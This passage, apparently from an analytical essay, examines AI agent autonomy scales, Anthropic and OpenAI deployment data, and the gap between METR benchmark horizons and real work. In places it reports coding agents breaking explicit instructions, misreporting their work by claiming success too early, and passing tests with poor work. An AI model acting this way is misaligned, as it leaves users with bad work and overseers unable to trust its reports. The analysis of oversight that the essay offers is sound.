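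Osmani argues that a single scale cannot describe all of these settings, and he separates how far one agent goes by itself from how many agents run at once and who coordinates them. Even for one agent, a single level may leave out a lot, as Reavis concedes when he asks whether a system should have one level or several. A company may let an agent read anything, require approval for edits and forbid payments. The agent's level summarizes those rules, but someone deciding whether the agent is safe needs to see the rules themselves.

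Levels are still useful for administration. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorise a Level 1 system and review it once a year, while a Level 4 system, which people only monitor, would need an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. An agent could also drop from Level 3 to Level 1 automatically when the software detects something unusual.

### What "leads" means in Anthropic's index

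Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a different sort of level, which newspapers reported on in September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February.

The levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. O\*NET is a database of American jobs and the tasks they involve. Epoch AI wanted a more detailed equivalent for AI research so that it could track how much of the work AI does. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to 5. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large pieces of the task under close human direction, and the human makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At level 4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a high-level request,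 while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5 ("autonomous"), there is little or no human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic applied the scale to itself by taking about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, and none was rated level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a level 5 system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

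The index measures who does the work, so it doesn't directly show what Claude is able or allowed to do. A task may be at level 3 because Claude cannot manage it alone or because the company does not let it try. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months could come from better models, looser rules or both. The word "supervises" is also vague, since it could describe a person who follows every command or one who reads the result at the end of the day. Anthropic rightly reports its oversight of agents as a separate measurement in the same post.

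Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI work. Outsiders have few ways to check the ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

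By now five scales are in play, and the same number means something different on each.

| Scale | What it rates | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent leads and consults the user | The user approves and removes obstacles |
| Zheng and colleagues (allowed autonomy) | What the organisation permits | The agent acts under supervision | People set goals and limits but approve no steps |
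| Reavis | How an action gets authorised | The agent acts alone within set limits | The agent acts alone across a broad area, and people monitor |
| Osmani | How a programmer works with agents | One agent pursues a measurable goal | Several agents work in parallel |
| Epoch AI | How much of a task AI does | AI does large pieces under close direction | AI does most of it, and a person approves the output |

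A supplier who advertises a "Level 4 agent" without naming a scale has told a buyer very little.

### One agent at three levels

Suppose the company with the coding agent uses it in three teams, with the same model and tools. In the payments team, a programmer asks for one small change at a time and approves every command. The programmer is an operator, and the deployment is at A1.

A second team maintains a tool for internal reports. The agent drafts a plan, takes comments on it, works in its own copy of the project, and asks about any choice the plan did not settle. A programmer reads the finished change before it goes into use. The user acts as a consultant, and the deployment is at A3.

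The third team has the agent refresh invented customer records, which programmers use for testing, on a machine with no connection to real customers. The agent works overnight, chooses its own steps and publishes the records without anyone reading them first. Staff can see a log and switch the agent off, so they are observers. Because they set the goal and limits beforehand, the deployment is at A4.

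If the agent has a 16-hour horizon, it has that horizon in all three teams, but its autonomy level depends on the team. If the payments programmer got tired of the permission requests and turned them off, the agent's level in that team would rise at once, although its abilities had not changed. If the company installed a better model, the horizon would grow, but all three levels would stay the same until somebody changed a setting.

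### No test for a deserved level

Feng and colleagues come closest to a formal check with their proposal for autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body, perhaps a government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company, would issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests and then grant the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool that can alter a database or moving the agent to a new environment.

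Other developers could consult the certificates when combining agents. A group of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, and a group of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

A certificate of this kind would help a deployer who needs to know that an agent will ask before it acts. But it would show only that the agent does not exceed its level. Feng and colleagues say that an autonomy case differs from a safety case in this respect. A company that wants to stop approving commands would still need evidence that the higher level would be acceptable.

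They suggest determining an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen pass rate, it counts as Level 5. If it falls short, testers allow more help in each round, first letting a user approve or reject its actions, then letting the user give advice, and so on. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to reach the pass rate. Testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

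This fits badly with the claim that autonomy is a design decision, because the least help an agent needs largely measures its ability. Two agents may fail the solo round for different reasons. One lacks the skill, while the other is able to do the task but was designed to wait for an approval that nobody gives. If both succeed once a user is there to approve their actions, the test puts them at the same level, although the first needs a better model and the second a change of settings. The result also depends on the required pass rate. With a threshold of 50%, an agent that fails nearly half its tasks could count as fit for Level 5. The evaluation does record how much human help the agent used, which METR's tests do not.

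The other scales have no test. In the ExxonMobil method, the deciding question is whether the risk is acceptable, and reviewers answer it with the company's existing questionnaires. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work whether different reviewers would assign the same level. Reavis asks what an audit of a claimed level would look like but gives no answer. Lassiter and Bent found no standardised repository for evaluating the characteristics of agents, so there is no shared set of methods to borrow from.

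Osmani's advice is less formal but draws on a deployer's own work. He suggests recording, for each level, how often people step in, how much work they have to redo and how many defects get past review. He also recommends going back over the last ten tasks to see whether the chosen level would still be right. He doesn't say what figures would justify moving up a level, and ten tasks would reveal only very common failures. He argues that the level should depend on how the work can be checked, not on what the task is called. On his account, a payment system rewrite with strong tests, reviewing agents and a clean way to undo it can justify more independence than a documentation job with no authoritative version to check against.

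## How much independence do people give agents in practice?

Only deployers who keep logs can follow Osmani's advice to record how often people step in. The companies that run the models have logs from all their customers, and Anthropic published a detailed analysis of its logs in February 2026.

The study drew on two sources, Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Claude Code gave the researchers whole sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The public API, through which other companies' software calls Anthropic's models, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. Anthropic cannot tell which API requests belong to the same job, so the researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file or sending a message) and assessed each one separately.

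Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they used Claude to judge how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and how much harm a mistake could do. Anthropic checked these judgements against internal data where it could. The clock times are the most reliable numbers in the study because they required no judgement by a model.

### Short turns and a long tail

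Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, a single stretch of work between stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so only a tiny share of turns got much longer.

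Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes the extra interruptions to a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, since someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one beforehand and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it midway.

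That is plausible, but the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Everyone in the comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to turn approvals off from the start. Interruptions also don't always mean that the user caught a mistake. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had the help they needed in 7%.

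On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to the number of approvals that long jobs require. Supervision therefore seems less common on the work where an agent is most likely to go wrong.

The agent can also limit its own independence by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It sought approval before an action in only 11% of cases. Anthropic regards these stops as a form of oversight, but concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The stops also help only when the model recognises that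 it is unsure.

### What the tool calls did

In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are reassuring, but the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no person was involved, but sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was. Customers may, however, review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

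The 0.8% is the share of calls that were irreversible, but a deployer would rather know the share of jobs that include an irreversible call. An agent that looks up 99 records and then emails a customer makes one irreversible call in a hundred, but does so in every job. Agents that make many calls in a row also count for more in the sample. Almost half of the sample came from software engineering, where people can usually test and revert a change. Even at 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

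Claude also scored the calls for risk and for autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The risk score for trading looks low for an agent that spends money by itself. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as measurements.

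### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from this that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more independence than they exercise in practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI promote a similar idea. All three companies earn money when people delegate more, which is a reason to look closely at the evidence.

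Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. If better models had been the only cause, run times should have risen in steps, so people were presumably learning to use capacity that already existed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

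Anthropic also compares the 99.9th percentile turn, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison shows very little, because the first figure is how long the agent runs and the second is how long the tasks take people. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would close the gap. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. "Handle" is also a generous word here, because the model fails half the time on five-hour tasks.

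OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because it estimates how long people's requests to Codex would take a human. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, 70.2% one of more than an hour, and 25.6% one of more than eight hours. A model made the estimates from transcripts of a random 0.1% of users, and OpenAI calls them directional. One request is enough to put someone in the top group, and the figures don't show whether Codex succeeded. Still, a quarter of users had tried to delegate more than eight hours of work, which is not far from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Many people don't seem to be holding back much, at least in the size of the jobs they try.

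Changes in who uses Claude Code make the trends harder to interpret. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to be cautious, so individuals could have been steadily loosening their supervision even while the median stayed flat. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, some users were letting the agent run longest where mistakes mattered least, which would be sensible and not a sign of wasted capacity.

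The strongest objection is that people may have good reasons for the gap between what agents can do and how much independence they get. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from public software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. About 90% took extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. When the log included how a problem ended, the developer had to correct the agent in 91% of cases.

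The low rate of lasting damage may be evidence of the overhang, or damage may have been rare because people were watching. The data cannot settle this, because they include only episodes that somebody noticed and complained about. The severity ratings are also shaky, since the model that assigned them matched human experts on 64% of a check sample.

Some people also want to keep control however capable the agent is, so better models alone would not close this part of the gap between what agents can do and the independence they are given. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 situations in everyday life and work. Respondents were often content for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision, and those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

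Anthropic has therefore shown that models could run for longer than most users let them, but not that they could do so safely. The best evidence that they could is the figures from its own staff. But those people know the tool unusually well and use it on software, where errors are comparatively easy to find, and Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

### Model, user and product

According to Anthropic, the model, the user and the product together determine how much independence an agent exercises. The model either asks the user for input or proceeds without it. The user chooses the tasks and how closely to supervise them, and the product sets the available options and the defaults.

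*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around models (the harness), treats autonomy as a setting in that software, much as Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision. But people using the same settings can give an agent very different amounts of freedom.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found that the agent did more per prompt when the user had more expertise in the task. Claude rated each user's expertise from how they gave directions and corrections. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent in a typical novice session and about twelve in an expert one. A precise request lets the agent do more before it needs another. The link between expertise and actions per prompt held after controlling for the type and value of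 the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family.

The same study found that, on average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

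Later permission data show a similar division. In August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. The 97% alone is weak evidence for that, because most of the commands were probably harmless and the company was making the case for automatic review. But software practitioners describe the same habit. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully.

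Many users had already stopped answering permission requests. By the August report, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks, and 62% of users had at some time either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. As of June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule allowing some of these commands to run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice means nearly any action. These users have little permission left to give, so they can increase the agent's independence only by setting it larger tasks or checking its results less.

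The figures don't show how much of this freedom came from trust and how much from impatience. A user might turn off approvals after watching an agent do fifty similar jobs well, or because the requests are annoying. Only the first reason is based on evidence about the agent, but both appear in the data as the same setting.

People who never change an agent's settings give it whatever independence the default allows. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) described Claude Code's default as requiring the user's approval for each file write and shell command. When auto mode became the default in August, people who had never changed the setting immediately gave the agent much more independence, though neither its ability nor their confidence in it had changed.

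*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates 30 agent products from L1 to L5, where a higher level means less human involvement. Chat assistants fall between L1 and L3 because they wait for the next message, while browser agents reach L4 or L5 and leave little chance to step in midway. Agents built on business platforms often run at L3 to L5 once deployed, and an incoming email or a database change can start them with no person present. Only 20 of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. On some business platforms, the only way to stop one agent is to stop them all or withdraw the whole deployment, so interruption rates like Claude Code's would mean little there.

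OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users within the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents. Sixty hours is equivalent to seven or eight agents running throughout an eight-hour working day. One person could not follow all of that work step by step, even if every agent were set to ask for approval.

### Data from outside the laboratories

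Outside researchers rarely see usage logs, but some developers publish theirs. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had installed a tool that records their work with coding agents. They repeated several of Anthropic's measurements on the Claude Code sessions to compare the results.

| Measure | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 |
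|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| Turns in which the agent asks for clarification | More than the user interrupts, on complex tasks | About 3% |

The two studies agree that most turns are very short and a few are very long, but they disagree about whether the agent stops to ask more often than the user interrupts. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification less often than users interrupted it, and much less often than Anthropic reported. Some of the difference may come from how they counted stops. Their example is the agent's use of a special question tool, so a question in ordinary text might not count. Until someone reconciles the two findings, a deployer should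 not rely on an agent to ask at the right moment.

After the agent finished responding to a prompt, these users also objected roughly 46% of the time, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a fault. This rate was about the same whether the agent had written nearly all the code in the final version or the user had written all of it. "Vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, rose from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months, while the rates of interruption and objection stayed fairly stable.

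The logs also support the idea that people pay most attention to plans. The tool call that ends an agent's planning stage made up 0.1% of all calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. Many users read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed anything.

SWE-chat has obvious biases. Its contributors are early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. A session reaches the dataset only if the developer saves the work, so some of the worst failures are missing. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids that last problem by including sessions that ended in an error or whose changes nobody accepted. It covers 635,886 sessions, nearly all run by GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, on 40,565 popular GitHub projects. The agent submits its work as a proposed change, so the data could show what happens when people mainly check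 the finished product.

For agents outside programming, the independent evidence is mostly indirect. *How are AI agents used?* examined 177,436 published tools that developers can connect to agents from different makers. A commentary on it, *177,000 MCP Tools and the Action-Tool Explosion* (2026), reports that tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of usage in the 16 months to February 2026. This can be consistent with Anthropic's 0.8% figure, because most changes, such as an edit to a file, are reversible. But the usage figures don't show whether a person has to approve each action, such as a payment.

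## Does success in tests carry over to real work?

Usage logs show how much work people hand to agents, but rarely whether the agents got it right. OpenAI has published figures on both. In September and November 2026 it released success rates for tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents, grouped by how long each task would have taken a person. These success rates are the closest available equivalent to a time horizon for real work, and they are much lower than METR's tests would suggest.

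### What OpenAI's researchers got back

OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The table compares these rates with the success rates that METR's curve predicts for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, using the slope of 1 from the earlier example and the geometric mean of each range's endpoints (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

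| Human time for the task | METR's curve, 16-hour horizon | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 85% | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 74% | 13% | 35% |

The comparison is rough, because the 16-hour figure is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's staff use OpenAI's models. But the curve would still predict about 80% and 66% with the 11-hour horizon that METR estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure.

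The average also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of work. These are OpenAI's estimates, as reported by OpenAI, TechRadar and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad categories and others cover a single kind of task.

| Work given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
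| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code, even though most of METR's tasks are programming tasks. A likely reason is that inference code has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, whereas a test task comes with everything the agent needs. Monitoring a training run mostly means reading measurements and noticing when something looks wrong, which an agent can do without knowing why the system was built as it was.

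Staff behaviour at OpenAI supports the high score for technical questions. According to OpenAI's September report, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those questions instead. People would presumably have gone back to their colleagues if the agents' answers had been useless.

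Despite the agents' failures, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). An agent that fails half the time can be very useful to someone who checks its work and can try again.

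### How OpenAI decided what counted as a success

In OpenAI's September analysis, an AI agent looked for evidence of how each task had turned out and labelled it a success or a failure. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and dropped any point on its charts based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would have taken, since in most cases nobody was timed doing the same job.

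Leaving out uncertain outcomes could greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier reached a verdict on 70% of the tasks and found that half of those had succeeded. The true success rate could be anywhere from 35%, if every unclear task failed, to 65%, if every one succeeded. The unclear cases probably include much of the work that is hard to check, such as a design document or a judgement about which experiment to run next. If agents are worse at such work, as METR's newer tests suggest, the published rates are too high.

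The September figures also count tasks that an agent finished with help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If agents had succeeded on 40% of such tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 20% without help. Some of the assisted tasks might have succeeded anyway, because people sometimes step in when they don't need to, and an intervention could be anything from a short clarification to a rescue of the whole job.

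OpenAI says the November rates count tasks that agents completed on their own, and it changed its method between the two reports, so the two series should not be joined into one trend. The September report also announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figures show that human direction is an important condition.

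Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that changes in these choices, as well as better models, may explain part of the rise. The success rate will understate how much the agents have improved if people hand over harder work as they come to trust them, and overstate it if people learn what the agents are good at and stop delegating other tasks.

According to the September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which should have lowered the success rate. But agents' output also grew notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November data, which should have raised it. For example, if half the tasks are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are inference code, with a 25% success rate, the average is 52%. If monitoring grows to three quarters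 of the tasks, the average rises to about 66%, although the agent has not improved at anything.

The selection makes both the level and the trend of the figures hard to interpret. People don't usually give an agent a job they expect it to fail, so its success rate on a random sample of the researchers' work would probably be lower than 46%.

### How large is the gap?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* is the most detailed attempt to measure the gap. It compares real work at an 80% success rate with estimates based on benchmarks, using OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The Google chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend. By Naam's reading, the agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

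He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers giving the agent ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in its tools. He argues that the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change the overall conclusion much. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast in which AI very rapidly takes over AI research, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

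These ratios imply benchmark-based 80% horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI and a little over six for Google. METR did not measure either horizon; Naam converted them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb described earlier. Using the four hours he reads off METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview instead, the gap is 15 times for OpenAI and 27 times for Google. This version compares models from different companies, but it does not depend on extending a trend beyond METR's measurements.

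The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. Drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. METR's 50% horizon for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is at least about seven times the 50% horizon from OpenAI's figures.

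The benchmark figure is higher for more recent models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and similar models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the gap is about 18-fold. This is a rough upper estimate, because the claim is second-hand and METR's new suite differs from the old one.

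Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. A curve through the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, or one doubling every five months. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's updated trend, so at 50% success, the horizon grew somewhat more slowly on real work than on the benchmark.

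The 80% horizon barely moved, from 13 minutes to 16. That agrees with Naam, but the calculation is too imprecise to confirm his view. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure from 12 to 21. Both figures are also far below the two-to-eight-hour tasks used to draw the curve. The data do show that agents got much better at tasks they used to fail, which flattens the curve but does little to lengthen the tasks they can do reliably.

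### Whose hours?

Much of the gap may come from how people count hours. METR times outsiders, who are slower than people who already know the code. Naam mentions this and puts the usual estimate of the difference at up to ten times, but says the gaps he found are much bigger.

METR's evidence allows a larger correction, since its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders on the same repairs. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon becomes one to three hours, a range that includes OpenAI's two and a quarter hours. A four-hour horizon at 80% becomes 13 to 48 minutes, which includes OpenAI's 16 minutes. Google's nine minutes falls just below that range.

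If OpenAI's classifier based its estimates on a researcher who knows the codebase, and if METR's ratios apply at OpenAI, the difference in reference workers could account for nearly all of the gap between OpenAI's data and METR's measured horizons. Naam's 33-fold gap would still have a factor of about two to seven unexplained. Whether a large gap remains therefore depends on whether one trusts the conversion from the Epoch index.

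Both conditions are uncertain. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, and that human could be an insider or an outsider. METR's ratios come from repairs to one organisation's software. They may be much too high for a task such as summarising the results of an experiment, where knowing the code saves less time.

Familiarity with a project also shortens the time a person needs for a task without making it any easier for the agent, which has to learn how the project works from its files and what the user typed. A researcher may fix a fault in ten minutes because she remembers changing the same file last month, while the agent has to work out which of several hundred files is responsible. The insider's time on such a task is a poor guide to how hard the task is for the agent.

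### Unclear requests

In the article on measurement discussed earlier, Lee points out that real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that goals can change during the work. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is good. A benchmark removes these problems on purpose, so that the person and the agent get a fair test.

Testing also removes technical problems. METR says it often has to restart evaluations because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. In ordinary use, an agent that loses its connection halfway through may leave the job unfinished, and a classifier that reads the session may record a failure.

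Naam was therefore right to adjust for unclear requests and broken tools if the aim is to compare the model's ability in the two settings. The lower, unadjusted figure is better for estimating how often an agent will deliver what was asked, because vague requests and broken tools are part of the job. The comparison with people is also not quite fair to the agents, since a colleague given an impossible request would also fail, or would report the problem. The success rate does not distinguish an agent that reports the problem from one that invents an answer.

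### Code that passes and code that people can use

METR's first study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work examined how agents' work is scored. Automatic scoring only runs the tests, whereas in holistic scoring people judge whether the work as a whole is good enough, as a colleague would before accepting it. A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable because nobody could maintain it, it lacks documentation, or it breaks something the tests don't cover. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" under holistic scoring.

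Even a small drop would have a large effect on the horizon at high success rates. Take the curve with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 1, and suppose that a reviewer would turn down one in ten of the programs that pass the tests, whatever their length. The success rate on a task of t hours is then

p(t) = 0.9 × 16 / (16 + t)

The 50% horizon falls from 16 hours to just under 13, which few people would notice, but the 80% horizon falls from four hours to two. If the reviewer turns down one in five passing solutions, the 50% horizon is still more than nine and a half hours, but no task is short enough for an 80% success rate. If the reviewer turns down half, no task is short enough for a 50% success rate either.

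A constant rejection rate is a simplification, since reviewers probably find more to object to in longer work. The example still helps explain why real work looks so much worse at 80% than at 50%. Shortening the task makes an agent more likely to pass the tests, but it doesn't help with faults the tests don't cover.

Some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it, according to Infobae. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that staff also rated themselves above the models at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one doubted that this advantage would last long.

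### METR's attempt at harder-to-score work

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds work that requires judgement to the tests. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

Success in tests probably carries over only partly to real work. This is because the training that has improved models on problems with checkable answers is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

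The early results fit this. METR's staff found none of the model-designed tests useful, but the designs improved. METR describes the designs of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the two news accounts disagree about how to describe a borderline result. Either way, the models are further behind on this work than on programming tasks, where they finish jobs that take a person days.

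The new tests will not settle this question soon. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but thinks much more work is needed. A person has to read each design, and staff who score their own organisation's tests may share the same blind spots. METR can run six attempts at each of 228 automatically scored tasks in a week or two, but it could not easily have experts grade nearly 1,400 open-ended pieces of work.

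For a deployer, the causes of the gap matter more than whether it is 7 times or 40. Part of the gap comes from counting a newcomer's hours instead of an insider's. That is a difference in units, and a deployer can roughly correct for it by dividing METR's figure by 5 to 18. Vague requests, missing context and poor work that passes its tests also contribute to the gap, but they cause failures in actual use. Poor work that passes its tests is the hardest of these for a deployer to notice, because the agent reports success and the test results support it.

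## Can a horizon by itself justify independence?

Dividing a horizon by 5 to 18 converts it roughly into insiders' hours, but the result is still only an aid to estimating how often an agent will succeed. Many people want to conclude more from it, namely that they can stop watching the agent. Their reasoning takes this form:

1. The agent has a 50% horizon of H hours.
2. This task would take a skilled person less than H hours.
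3. Therefore the agent can do the task.
4. Therefore the agent may do the task alone.

Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Relying on them comes close to going from step 3 to step 4 with no further evidence, even though that argument looks too crude for anyone to make when written out like this. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review says people often misread METR's chart because its measures are complicated.

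### Where the steps break

Step 3 is too strong. The agent fails half the time on tasks of length H, and almost as often on slightly shorter tasks. Length also predicts success poorly when the kind of work changes.

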